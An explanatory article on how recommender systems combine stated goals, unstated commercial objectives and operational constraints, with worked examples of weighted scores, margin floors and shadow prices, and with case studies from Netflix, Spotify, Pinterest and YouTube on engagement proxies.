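# Unstated objectives and operational constraints in recommender systems

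## What a recommender system does and where its goals come from

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user from a larger collection, such as films, songs, products, hotel rooms or other people's posts. These systems exist because the collections have grown far too large for anyone to look through, and on some services they now influence most of what people choose. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix, estimated in *The Netflix Recommender System* that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours streamed on the service, with search accounting for the rest.

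Operators usually say that a recommender system helps people find things they will like. That can be true but incomplete, because the system's selections also affect which suppliers earn money, how long customers stay and what the operator has to pay. Operators often build some of these considerations into the software, and following a single request helps show where they enter the process.

### One request, from catalogue to screen

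When a subscriber to a film service switches on the television, a row labelled "picked for you" appears almost at once. Scoring the whole catalogue in detail at every visit would take too long, even if it found better films, so large services narrow the catalogue in steps. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 papers on methods that companies had tried out on live users, and attributes this multi-stage design to the need for speed.

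Candidate retrieval comes first and cuts the stock to a short list that later stages can score in detail. For the film row, the list might hold a few hundred titles similar to ones the subscriber has finished. The social network X has published the core code of its "For You" feed. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, two components retrieve candidates for that feed. One fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other uses machine learning to find posts from the rest of the network.

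Some influences act before retrieval starts, since a film the service has no right to show is not in the catalogue. Others enter through the choice of sources. An operator can add a source that supplies its own productions, for example, or whatever is popular that week. When X updated its published code in May 2026, it included new components for advertisements and for candidate sourcing. Decisions at this stage matter because later stages cannot recommend an item that missed the short list, however well it would have scored.

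Filtering then removes candidates that must not appear. According to Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026), X removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and posts by blocked authors before scoring, then runs a final visibility check after selecting the top posts. A film service might remove titles unsuitable for a child's profile. Online shops have to check inventory, since recommending an out-of-stock item leads to a failed purchase. Legal, safety and supply constraints mostly apply at this stage, as yes-or-no rules. These rules are hard for users to notice because a removed film leaves no gap in the row.

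Each remaining candidate receives a ranking score, usually a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. X's model predicts more than fifteen actions. For the film row, the predictions might cover whether the subscriber will start a title and whether they will finish it. The sum can also include business factors and features of the offer that matter to both buyer and seller. Zhang (2026) notes in *The Limits of Recommender Systems* that Amazon says its search rankings take account of price, delivery speed and return rates.

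The last stage assembles the page or feed. Netflix has tens of thousands of possible rows for a typical member, and an algorithm chooses and orders a few dozen of them for relevance and variety. Before 2015, a fixed template set the type of row in each position. Other algorithms pick the supporting material, such as which image to show for a film and whether to mention that it won an Oscar or resembles something the member watched recently. Layout can have commercial as well as aesthetic effects. In 2011 eBay redesigned its product pages to give a prominent spot to the cheapest offer from a top-rated seller, which rewards sellers for cutting prices. Retailers also use separate "business rules" at this stage to add products that are on sale or more profitable to an otherwise personalized list, a practice that *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) describes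 as common.

*Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking toward Personal Agent-Mediated Recommendation* (Zhu, 2026) argues that the usual description of recommendation as ranking hides most of what the platform decides. Platforms also control which items can become candidates, what evidence the system may use, and what explanation the user gets. Zhu proposes that software acting for the user take over those decisions, but the description holds whether or not one accepts the proposal.

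Engineers continually change recommender systems and use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. They give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Netflix's tests focused on whether members kept their subscriptions and how much they watched over the medium term. Over the years, the measure used to choose between versions will shape retrieval, scoring and layout together, even if it doesn't appear in any formula.

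### Stated goals, operational objectives and constraints

A recommender system's stated goal is what its operator publicly says the system is for. Netflix, for example, tells members on a help page that its system is meant to help them find a show, film or game "to enjoy with ease".

An operational objective is a quantity that the operator builds, tunes or tests the system to increase, and a system can have several. On the same help page, Netflix explains that it uses feedback from each visit to improve its predictions of "what you're most likely to watch". Watching and enjoying overlap a great deal, but people sometimes sit through things they don't much like. The tests that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described in 2015 add another quantity, retention, which is the share of subscribers who stay. So Netflix tells members that its goal is enjoyment, its models predict viewing, and the company (at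 least at that time) judged changes largely by whether people cancelled. This doesn't make the stated goal false, because a subscriber who keeps finding good films has a reason to keep paying, and the company presumably counts on that. But when a change affects enjoyment and retention differently, the tests favour the version that keeps more subscribers.

An operational constraint is a limit the system must respect whatever its objective. On a film streaming service, for example, a row holds only so many titles, licences cover certain films in certain countries, and the page has to load before the subscriber gives up. Switching the objective from viewing hours to enjoyment would not change the licences. A rough way to tell an objective from a constraint is to ask whether the operator would always want more of the thing in question. This is often true of viewing hours, but it doesn't apply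 to a film's licence, which the service either has or lacks.

The same goal can be treated as a constraint or as part of the objective. A service that pays for each viewing could cap its total spending on expensive films, which is a constraint, or subtract the expected fee from each film's score, which makes saving money part of the objective. In both cases, expensive films rank lower and the subscriber cannot tell why.

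### Three ways an objective goes unstated

An unstated objective is an operational objective that users are not told about. Companies may sometimes conceal one deliberately, but this is hard to establish without evidence of what people inside the company knew and intended, which outsiders rarely have. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) observe in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that platforms are often reluctant to discuss anyone's interests but the user's, even though taking other interests into account is standard practice. Labels such as "Recommended for you" strengthen the impression that only the user's interests count. Platforms can also have another reason not to disclose their ranking rules, since publishing them teaches suppliers how to cheat, as the history of search-engine spam showed.

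Legal disclosure requirements have not settled the matter either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to document their ranking criteria, but early audits found significant gaps between the documents and what outside researchers could observe, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). These gaps could result from concealment, careless documentation, or researchers' limited access.

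A second possibility is that the operator has disclosed the objective, but in a technical paper or in terms that few users read. The music streaming service Spotify is a good example because its disclosure is better than most. Near the top of its page about recommendations, Spotify says its goal is to "connect everyone with what they love". At the bottom, it adds that commercial considerations, such as what content costs or whether the company can make money from it, may in some cases influence recommendations.

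Spotify's help page gives Discovery Mode as an example of commercial influence on recommendations. An artist or label marks a song as a priority, which adds a signal to the algorithms behind personalized listening sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on streams of the song wherever the programme is active. Spotify maintains that it recommends only songs listeners will very probably enjoy, and that it takes note when they don't engage. Its terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*, go further than the help page and allow commercial considerations, "including Spotify's agreements with third parties", to influence the selection and placement of content in any part of the service. Burke and colleagues call the help-page statement buried and, in the same footnote, call such transparency rare in the industry. Both descriptions seem fair, since listeners can find the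 information if they look for it, but playing a personalized playlist gives them no reason to look.

Finally, data and metrics can produce an objective that nobody chose. Suppose the film service trains its model to predict viewing from past viewing. A film added yesterday has no history, so the model has little evidence about it and may give it a low score. Few people then see the film, so it gathers little history and its score stays low. Zou and Sun describe this as a persistent problem for online shops, where newly listed products can get too little exposure for long periods.

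The operator chose to maximize predicted viewing, and with these data a system that does so will favour established titles. The operator did not intend this, so in that sense it is a side effect and not an objective, but from outside it may look just like a policy of favouring established titles. It differs in practice from concealment, because a company asked for its policy on new films would have none to disclose.

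### Users, suppliers and the platform

Abdollahpouri and colleagues distinguish three parties to a recommendation: the consumers who receive it, the providers who supply or stand behind the items, and the system, by which they mean the platform itself. On a music service, the listener wants enjoyment, the label wants revenue and exposure, and the platform wants revenue and loyal customers. These aims agree much of the time, since a service that bores its listeners is of little value to labels, but they can also conflict. Burke and colleagues imagine a service that earns more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones trying to build an audience. They also include people affected less directly, such as songwriters who live on royalties, or children who end up with the books that a system suggested to their teacher.

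Abdollahpouri and colleagues give the difference between serving the user and serving several parties an exact form. Let *r(u,i)* be user *u*'s recorded response to item *i*, for instance a rating, and let *f(u,i)* be the score the system assigns. In a system oriented purely to the user, one expects that

if *r(u,i)* ≥ *r(u,j)*, then *f(u,i)* ≥ *f(u,j)*.

Under this condition, an item the user likes less never outranks one they like more. The condition can fail when the ranking also serves the interests of suppliers or the platform, and the score then no longer predicts what the user would prefer. But a failure doesn't prove that the ranking serves someone else's interests, because predictions can be wrong and a page may include weaker matches for the user's own benefit. Netflix, for example, varies its rows partly because several people in a household often share an account.

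The first recommender systems suggested newsgroup posts, which had no price, or music, films and restaurants that the systems' makers did not sell. The makers had no stake in the transaction, so they could treat the task as predicting the rating a user would give. For years, when Netflix rented DVDs by post, it also equated recommendation with predicting how many stars, from one to five, a member would give a film, and it ran a public competition to improve those predictions. It did so partly because a rating was the main sign it received that anyone had watched the disc. Streaming gave the company records of what people watched, when, on which device, and what they had passed over, and it concluded that there were better ways to help people choose than relying on high predicted ratings.

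*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* presents a recent model of Netflix viewing that can be used to estimate how much newer methods increase engagement, meaning recorded activity such as viewing. One older method, matrix factorization, describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers, and researchers used it widely for rating prediction. Replacing the current system with matrix factorization would lower engagement by an estimated 4%, and ranking by popularity would lower it by an estimated 12%. These figures don't measure how much enjoyment members would lose.

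### Independent advice and fifteen other objectives

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) gives the fullest list of objectives a platform might pursue. Its benchmark is independent advice, meaning the recommendation that a well-informed adviser with no stake in the choice would give. It then sets out fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart systematically from that benchmark.

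| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetization; own-offer monetization; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

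Immediate value capture covers gains the platform can collect now, in money or in data. Own-offer monetization is the familiar case, and *Agentic AI* cites audit evidence that Amazon's recommender systems favour the company's private-label products over comparable ones from other sellers. Objectives in the future-value group bring gains later. To preserve its gateway, a platform may rank a supplier lower for offering better terms elsewhere, so that users have less reason to bypass the platform. The remaining group includes some aims that most people would welcome and some they would not. The Chinese guidance of 2025 and 2026 that Zhang describes, which urged platforms to give more weight to product quality and sellers' service records, could be placed in this group under welfare and public interest.

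A departure from independent advice therefore does not prove harm. Franck and Peitz (2026) point out in a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, that an unfiltered catalogue would be the wrong benchmark because selecting and ordering are part of the service.

It can be hard to work out what an independent adviser would recommend. Suppose a buyer would get £100 of value from one coat, priced at £90, and £80 from another, priced at £50. The first coat ranks higher on value alone, but an adviser who cares only about the buyer would subtract the price and recommend the second, which leaves the buyer £30 better off rather than £10. If both coats cost the same to make, a rule that counts the buyer's and the seller's gains equally favours the first coat, because the price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Franck and Peitz derive this result in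 general form. A ranking that ignores price can therefore differ from independent advice without favouring the platform.

Subscribers to a flat-rate film service pay the same whatever they watch, but what they want tonight may conflict with what they would want on reflection. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note this tension in systems for health and lifestyle advice. Even an adviser with no stake in the choice would have to decide which of the two preferences to serve.

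The taxonomy classifies a system's aims, but outsiders see only its rankings. Zhang mentions that the Chinese marketplace Pinduoduo reportedly favoured discounted items in its search results and recommendations during a mid-2024 sale. That could have been a service to buyers, a way to raise sales, or pressure on sellers who had little choice, and quite possibly it was all three. Chinese pricing rules issued in 2025 bar platforms from using lower search rankings to force price cuts.

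## How goals and limits are combined into one ranking score

An operator with several aims has to merge them into one ranking score. For user *u* and item *i*, the usual weighted sum looks like this:

*f(u,i)* = *w*₁ *p*₁*(u,i)* + *w*₂ *p*₂*(u,i)* + … + *v m(i)*

Each *p* is a prediction about what the user will do, such as the probability of a click, and each *w* is its weight. The last term is a business factor, here the margin *m(i)* that the operator earns on the item, multiplied by its own weight *v*. Some scores have no business term. For example, *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to the weighted expected playing time.

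Weights work as exchange rates between predictions. If a save has a weight of 10 and a click a weight of 1, one extra percentage point of save probability adds as much to the score as ten extra points of click probability. The size of a weight means little by itself because predictions come in different units. Suppose a video has a 5% chance of a like and an expected playing time of 20 seconds. With equal weights, playing time adds 400 times as much to the score. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers at Pinterest looked at how much each prediction contributed to the total when deciding which weights to adjust.

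Business terms can play a small part or a large one. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017), in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, give the example of a platform that prefers high-margin items when all else is equal. A small weight on margin has roughly this effect, since it only settles near-ties. At the other extreme is the score that a large online marketplace used for sponsored items until 2023, which Lu, Zhang and Zhu (2024) set out in *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking*:

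score = purchase probability × price × (commission rate + *w* × advertising rate)

The weight *w* balances two kinds of revenue. The score has no separate term for the buyer's interest, and a likely purchase counts only in proportion to the money it would bring in.

### Floors, caps and the shadow price

An operator can also pursue one goal and put a limit on another. It might maximize relevance while requiring a minimum average margin (a floor) or keeping total costs below some amount (a cap). This approach is closely related to a weighted sum.

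Suppose a shop shows one item to each of *n* users. Let *q(u,i)* be the predicted relevance of item *i* to user *u*, and let *i*ᵤ be the item that user *u* sees. The shop wants to

maximize Σ *q(u,i*ᵤ*)*, subject to (1/*n*) Σ *m(i*ᵤ*)* ≥ *M*,

where both sums run over users and *M* is the floor on average margin. Lagrange's method replaces the floor with a price. It adds a term that rewards margin above the floor and penalizes a shortfall, at some rate λ ≥ 0:

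*L* = Σ *q(u,i*ᵤ*)* + λ [Σ *m(i*ᵤ*)* − *nM*] = Σ [*q(u,i*ᵤ*)* + λ *m(i*ᵤ*)*] − λ*nM*

For a given λ, the final term is the same whatever the shop shows, and the rest is a sum with a separate term for each user. The shop therefore maximizes *L* by showing each user the item with the highest *q(u,i)* + λ*m(i)*, a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on margin. The shop then looks for the smallest λ at which its choices satisfy the floor. If the most relevant items already satisfy it, λ is zero and margin doesn't affect the ranking.

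λ is also the shadow price of the floor, meaning that a small increase in *M* lowers the best achievable average relevance by about λ times that increase. For a cap on costs, the sign changes and the shop ranks by relevance minus λ times cost. A film service can therefore get the same rows by capping its spending as by subtracting fees from its scores.

### An example with two users

Suppose the shop has two items. For user 1, item A has a relevance of 0.80 and item B 0.75. For user 2, A has a relevance of 0.90 and B 0.60. The shop earns a margin of 0.10 on A and 0.30 on B. It has four options:

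| User 1 sees | User 2 sees | Average relevance | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.850 | 0.10 |
| B | A | 0.825 | 0.20 |
| A | B | 0.700 | 0.20 |
| B | B | 0.675 | 0.30 |

Without any limit, both users see A. If the shop requires an average margin of 0.20, the best option is to show B to user 1 only, because B is nearly as good as A for user 1 but much worse for user 2.

Now suppose the shop uses a margin weight *w* instead. User 1 sees B when 0.75 + 0.30*w* exceeds 0.80 + 0.10*w*, that is, when *w* is above 0.25. User 2 sees B when *w* is above 1.5, so any weight between 0.25 and 1.5 gives the same result as the floor. The values 0.25 and 1.5 are also the shadow prices on either side of the floor. Lowering the floor from 0.20 to 0.10 would raise average relevance by 0.025, or 0.25 per unit of margin, and raising it to 0.30 would lower average relevance by 0.15, or 1.5 per unit.

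Someone who sees B go to user 1 and A to user 2 can't tell which rule the shop follows. It could be a floor of 0.20 or 0.15, a weight of 0.3 or 1.4, or a rule that prefers the higher-margin item whenever its relevance is within 10% of the best, since B's relevance is about 6% below the best for user 1 and 33% below for user 2. An outsider doesn't see the relevance predictions either, so the shop could instead be ignoring margin and predicting that user 1 prefers B.

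The rules can give different results when circumstances change. If the margin on A rises to 0.20, a shop with the floor goes back to showing A to both users, because that now satisfies the floor. A shop with a fixed margin weight of 1 would keep showing B to user 1, because B would score 1.05 and A would score 1.00.

A floor can also produce results that a weighted sum can't. Suppose the shop must earn at least 0.20 on user 2 alone, and it adds an item C with a relevance of 0.70 and a margin of 0.20. C is now the best item that satisfies the floor. But in a weighted sum, C beats A only if the weight is above 2 and beats B only if it is below 1, so C never comes first. C is still Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other item does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, note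 that a linear sum can reach every Pareto-optimal result when the frontier of best trade-offs is convex, but adding C makes the frontier non-convex. This matters less for averages over many users, because the shop can show A to half of the users who resemble user 2 and B to the other half, which gives the same margin as C and an average relevance of 0.75.

### A field test of a floor against a weighted sum

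The marketplace that Lu and colleagues studied replaced its sponsored-item score with a relevance floor. The new method maximizes expected revenue while keeping the list's relevance to at least a set share of the highest possible. As derived above, this amounts to ranking items by *v* + μ*r*, where *v* is expected revenue, *r* is the purchase probability and μ is the shadow price of the relevance floor. The software finds μ separately for each visit by doubling a trial value until the list meets the floor, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. It has to finish within a tenth of a second.

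In a 19-day experiment in 2022 covering 329.3 million visits, the new method raised revenue by 1.80% and purchases by 1.55% compared with the old score, which engineers had tuned for a long time. The average price paid did not rise, and Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to more relevant items. The new method also gave relevance its own term, which the old score lacked, and recalculated the trade-off at every visit. Either change could account for much of the improvement, so the experiment doesn't show that floors are better than weighted sums in general.

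Operators can also make revenue the constraint and the user's response the objective. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) describes a feed that maximizes clicks while keeping revenue above a threshold. Whichever is the constraint, the ranking depends on a weighted combination of the two, but an operator with a revenue threshold has no reason to give up clicks to exceed it.

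### Which objectives compete

Researchers call a system that balances several goals a multi-objective recommender system. Jannach and Abdollahpouri (2023), in *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems*, sort the goals into five types, which can overlap:

- Quality objectives concern the recommendations themselves. A list of *Star Wars* sequels for a *Star Wars* fan is accurate but not much use, so a service may trade some accuracy for novelty or variety.
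- Multistakeholder objectives set the interests of users, suppliers and the platform against each other. A hotel site might favour slightly dearer rooms for the commission, and also make sure that every hotel gets enough exposure to stay on the site.
- Time-horizon objectives set results now against results later. Clickbait headlines raise today's clicks and may cost a news site its readers' trust.
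- User-experience objectives concern presentation, for example whether to show a few options or the full range.
- Engineering objectives concern the cost of building and running the system. A more accurate model may be too expensive to train or too hard to debug.

The mathematics also depends on whether an objective is local or global. In *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems*, Abdollahpouri (2019) defines local objectives as those software can check within one user's list, such as variety, and global objectives as those that depend on everyone's lists together. Exposure for little-known items is global because two systems can recommend equally obscure items on average, while one gives two users ten different items between them and the other gives both users the same five. The margin floor in the two-user example is also global, so it can't be verified from a single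 user's list.

Giving weight to profit doesn't necessarily hurt users much. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe a randomized field study by Panniello and colleagues (2016), in which customers received personalized newsletters for nine weeks. An algorithm that balanced accuracy and profitability earned more than one that ignored profit, with no loss of consumer trust. In a separate user study of film recommendations by Azaria and colleagues (2013), profit-aware strategies markedly raised profit without a measurable drop in satisfaction. Such results are plausible where many users, like user 1, have a profitable item that suits them almost as well as their favourite. They are weaker evidence about heavier weights on profit, or about effects that take longer than a few weeks to appear.

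### Mostra and "content boosting"

Mostra is a research system for ordering tracks in radio-like listening sessions on Spotify. Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), who present it in *Mostra*, are unusually open about the platform's own objectives and what is sacrificed to pursue them. They used a week of listening data from 10 million users and gave each track-listener pair four yes-or-no labels. The satisfaction label records whether the listener played the track through, as a proxy for enjoyment. The discovery label marks tracks by artists the listener had never played, and the exposure label marks tracks by emerging artists.

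The last label, "content boosting", marks tracks that the platform wants people to play more because they are "of strategic importance". The paper's examples are world events, trends and honouring certain artists, and editors can supply the labels. The definition is broad enough to include commercial reasons. In past sessions, the share of boosted tracks had no correlation with how many tracks people finished, whereas sessions with more discoveries had lower completion.

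Mostra first uses a neural network to process all the available tracks together and predict how likely the listener is to finish each one. It then fills the playlist one position at a time. At each position, it discards any remaining track whose prediction is more than a set percentage, ε, below the highest. If the best track scores 0.80 and ε is 5%, only tracks scoring at least 0.76 remain. Mostra then adds a bonus for tracks that serve the other three objectives.

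The bonus depends on the square root of the number of tracks already chosen for each objective, so each additional track for the same objective adds less. Two tracks for one objective and one for another give √2 + √1, or about 2.4, while three for the same objective give √3, or about 1.7. The software also develops several promising partial playlists at once, so that one early choice doesn't determine the rest.

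Bugliarello and colleagues compared Mostra with a ranker trained only to predict completion and with a weighted sum that added a bonus for each of the other objectives. The figures below are NDCG scores for the first five tracks. NDCG is a standard ranking measure that runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when tracks with the given property are nearer the top.

| Method | Completed | Boosted | Emerging artist | Discovery |
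|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 68.8 | 29.0 | 45.6 | 17.0 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.01 | 69.5 | 31.4 | 47.2 | 16.9 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 64.9 | 45.2 | 61.5 | 26.9 |
| Weighted sum, weight 1 | 61.1 | 52.0 | 70.6 | 34.6 |
| Mostra, ε = 1% | 69.6 | 31.1 | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| Mostra, ε = 5% | 67.7 | 36.8 | 51.1 | 21.1 |
| Mostra, ε = 10% | 66.3 | 39.8 | 53.9 | 24.0 |

With ε at 1%, both boosted tracks and completed tracks moved up compared with the completion-only ranker. Further promotion of boosted tracks lowered completion. With ε at 10%, the figure for boosted tracks rose by about 11 points and the figure for completion fell by about 2.5.

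Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that Mostra gives designers much finer control than a weighted sum. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that Mostra does better on the other goals for the same loss of completion. If a service used the weight of 0.01 in 60% of sessions and 0.1 in the other 40%, it would match Mostra's completion figure at 5% and score about 37 for boosted tracks, 53 for emerging artists and 21 for discoveries, almost the same as Mostra. However, Mostra's threshold limits the damage from any single choice, which an average can't do.

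The comparison reordered tracks from past sessions. Nobody listened to the new playlists, so the comparison couldn't show whether people would tire of boosted tracks over time.

### Weights that software adjusts

Mostra's designers still had to choose ε by hand. Newer systems automate more of the tuning, partly because fixed weights go out of date. At Pinterest, choosing new weights often took weeks or months of experiments. The same weights then applied to every user while engineers kept retraining the underlying model.

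*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem at YouTube, where a ranking system maximizes a measure of long-term user satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set minimums. When the weights were fixed, one change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. After the team let the software update the weights during training, the same change moved it by 1.46%.

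A later YouTube system searches for the smallest weights that satisfy every floor and repeats the search regularly, for instance daily. If a floor already holds, its weight is zero. In *ACT*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the system on a model they had altered to depress one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weights. They identify this measure only as "a video property", so readers cannot tell what YouTube is protecting.

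Pinterest's software now uses data about the user and the context to choose weights for each request, picking from 49 combinations of a weight for saves and a weight for showing related images. In live tests, this raised the share of successful sessions, a core engagement measure, by 0.13%. People still decide how much saves matter relative to related images, using a single setting they can change without retraining anything.

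In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, Moor, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) go further and change the weight within a single list. Their method is for generative recommenders, which choose items one after another, much as a language model chooses words. The operator sets a minimum for the whole list, and the software raises the weight when the list falls behind and lowers it when the list is ahead. If a ten-track playlist must contain at least four tracks of some kind, the target is 0.4 per position. With a step size of 1, a starting weight of 1 rises to about 1.49 if the first track doesn't qualify and drops to about 0.55 if it does. In a large live test, the method improved the additional objectives by 1.8% without reducing user satisfaction.

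In a system like this, publishing the floor and what counts towards it would tell users more than publishing "the weight", which would tell them very little.

### What the score leaves out

You can't tell from a formula why its weights have the values they do. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose them using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Even a weight chosen purely for the user's benefit is hard to interpret. In the simplest version of their model, where content producers don't try to game the ranking, the best weight for an action is proportional to how well it indicates that the user values the item, divided by the variance of the prediction. If a like is twice as good a sign as a click but its prediction has four times the variance, it should get half the weight. A low weight on likes may therefore be due to having too little data to predict them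 well, rather than indifference to what people like.

A measure used to choose the weights, like retention in Netflix's tests, does not have to appear in the formula either. Jeunen and colleagues at the social media company ShareChat optimize the weights for a "North Star" measure such as long-term retention, growth or revenue. They tested the method on two platforms with more than 160 million monthly users each.

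Other objectives take effect before or after scoring. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a "strategy layer" that production systems place above their predictive models. This layer contains weights, filters, limits on how densely some types of content can appear, and rules for particular positions. A filter acts as an infinitely large negative weight in the formula. *MetaStrategy* has a language model generate the layer's whole set of rules for each request.

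Objectives can also influence which candidates are retrieved. The system in *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gives each objective a quota of places on the short list and trains some of the components that fill those places on examples selected for that objective. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that operators can shift the candidates towards business objectives by training the model further or by steering it as it generates them. Even if the final score measured only relevance, the candidates would still reflect these objectives.

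An objective may be hardest to spot in the training data. One method that Bugliarello and colleagues compared with Mostra changed the labels the model learned from, instead of adding a bonus or threshold at the ranking stage. A finished track counted for 1, a finished track that was also boosted counted for 2, and a skipped track counted for 0. The completion figure fell from 69 to about 54. The last step of this system only sorts tracks by predicted value, so an inspector who read that part of the code would find no weight on boosted tracks.

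## Engagement measures used in place of user benefit

Companies cannot directly observe how much a recommendation benefits a user, so they train and test their systems on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit. When Netflix rented DVDs, its proxy was the star rating. The Netflix Prize, the company's competition to predict ratings better, opened in October 2006 and offered $1 million for a 10% gain in accuracy. Entrants tried to lower the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. A model that misses one rating by one star and another by two has an error of √2.5, or about 1.6.

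A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009, but Netflix never adopted its complete entry. Normcore Tech's *Big Recsys Redux* (2019) quotes a press report saying that the improvement did not justify the engineering effort, and that the move from posting DVDs to streaming had changed what the company wanted from personalization. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that in 2015 Netflix still predicted ratings with algorithms that came out of the competition.

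By then, predicting ratings had become a minor concern for Netflix. The error measure gives a mistake about a film nobody would recommend the same weight as a mistake about the top suggestion, but a typical member looked at only 10 to 20 titles before losing interest. Netflix therefore judged the algorithm behind its "Top Picks" row only by the titles it ranked highest.

Netflix came to trust tests over opinions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. One looks more relevant and includes the original version of the series, but the other, which leans towards popular titles, did better in an A/B test. They add that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but a few compelling options work better in practice. "Better" here means that members watched more or stayed longer, so the example doesn't show which list they would have been happier with.

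### Why viewing time stands in for retention

In 2015 all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly subscriptions, and the company most wanted its changes to improve retention, which is hard to test. If two groups each have *n* members and half of each group stays, the standard error of the difference in retention is √(0.5/*n*), or 0.05 percentage points with 2 million members per group. A difference of 0.1 points, such as 50.05% against 49.95%, is two standard errors and only just detectable. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also give a figure of roughly 2 million. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many members.

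Netflix typically compared five to ten versions in one test. With 2 million members per version, a test would have used 10 to 20 million of the 65 million members Netflix had at the time, although it could run compatible tests on the same people. Each test also lasted two to six months. New members gave cleaner results because they had no habits from an older version, but few of them cancelled during their first month, which was free.

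Viewing time responds sooner than retention. Netflix had observed that improvements in the two were strongly correlated, so it compared versions on both. Many more tests raised viewing than detectably raised retention, and when only viewing showed a gain, it was the main evidence for the new version.

Netflix also used viewing time to check retention results. When a test showed better retention without more viewing, Netflix usually attributed the result to chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This is statistically sensible, but it makes it harder to justify a change that would help members while having them watch less.

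Hours watched are an awkward measure of a suggestion's value, because a single good suggestion might lead to one evening with a film or several weeks with a long series. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that counting total hours credits the series far too much, while counting each new title once probably credits the film too much.

Other companies also use chains of substitute measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. A company may set a goal such as daily users or revenue. Its teams then measure their progress over 6 to 12 months, and engineers decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week test. The ranking formula itself contains predictions such as the chance of a click. "The platform maximizes engagement" could refer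 to any of these levels.

Some proxies are closer to long-term value than others. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that predicts whether users will come back to images they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, the system raised several measures of clicks on revisited images by 0.95% to 1.42%. Someone who returns to a saved recipe a week later probably found it useful, which a single click would not show.

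### Does subscription revenue track what members get?

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that maximizing Netflix's revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got, because revenue came only from fees and members could easily cancel at any time. The argument has some merit, because a service that people can leave has to stay worth its price, while an advertising business can earn more from a longer session even if the viewer regrets it.

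A subscription service's revenue changes only when someone joins, leaves or returns. Suppose a service costs £10 a month and has 1,000 members. It is worth £30 a month to 990 of them and £9.50 to the other 10, who are about to cancel. Adding £1 of value for those 10 keeps them and brings in £100 a month. Adding £5 of value for each of the 990 would create £4,950 of benefit but no extra revenue. The service could lose £15 of value for each of the 990 and still keep them all.

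Word of mouth narrows this gap, because happier members may persuade their friends to join. Netflix tried to estimate the effect by comparing countries where it had made a change with countries where it hadn't. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt conclude that a change that keeps more members might attract a comparable number of new ones, but they call the estimates "quite unreliable".

Cancellations are also a noisy measure of how much subscribers value the service. Netflix lost a low single-digit percentage of its subscribers each month, and much of that came from failed payments. The argument has weakened further since 2015 because Netflix now sells a cheaper plan with advertisements, which gives it a direct reason to want more viewing. Retention is still a better measure of value than clicks, but it mostly shows whether the people closest to leaving still find the service worth having.

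### YouTube's watch time and Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's account that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term. Users click before seeing a video, so a misleading title can attract clicks, but watch time at least depends on the video itself.

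A better proxy for user benefit can look worse in a short test. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, a two-week launch test would probably have been misleading about the long-term effect.

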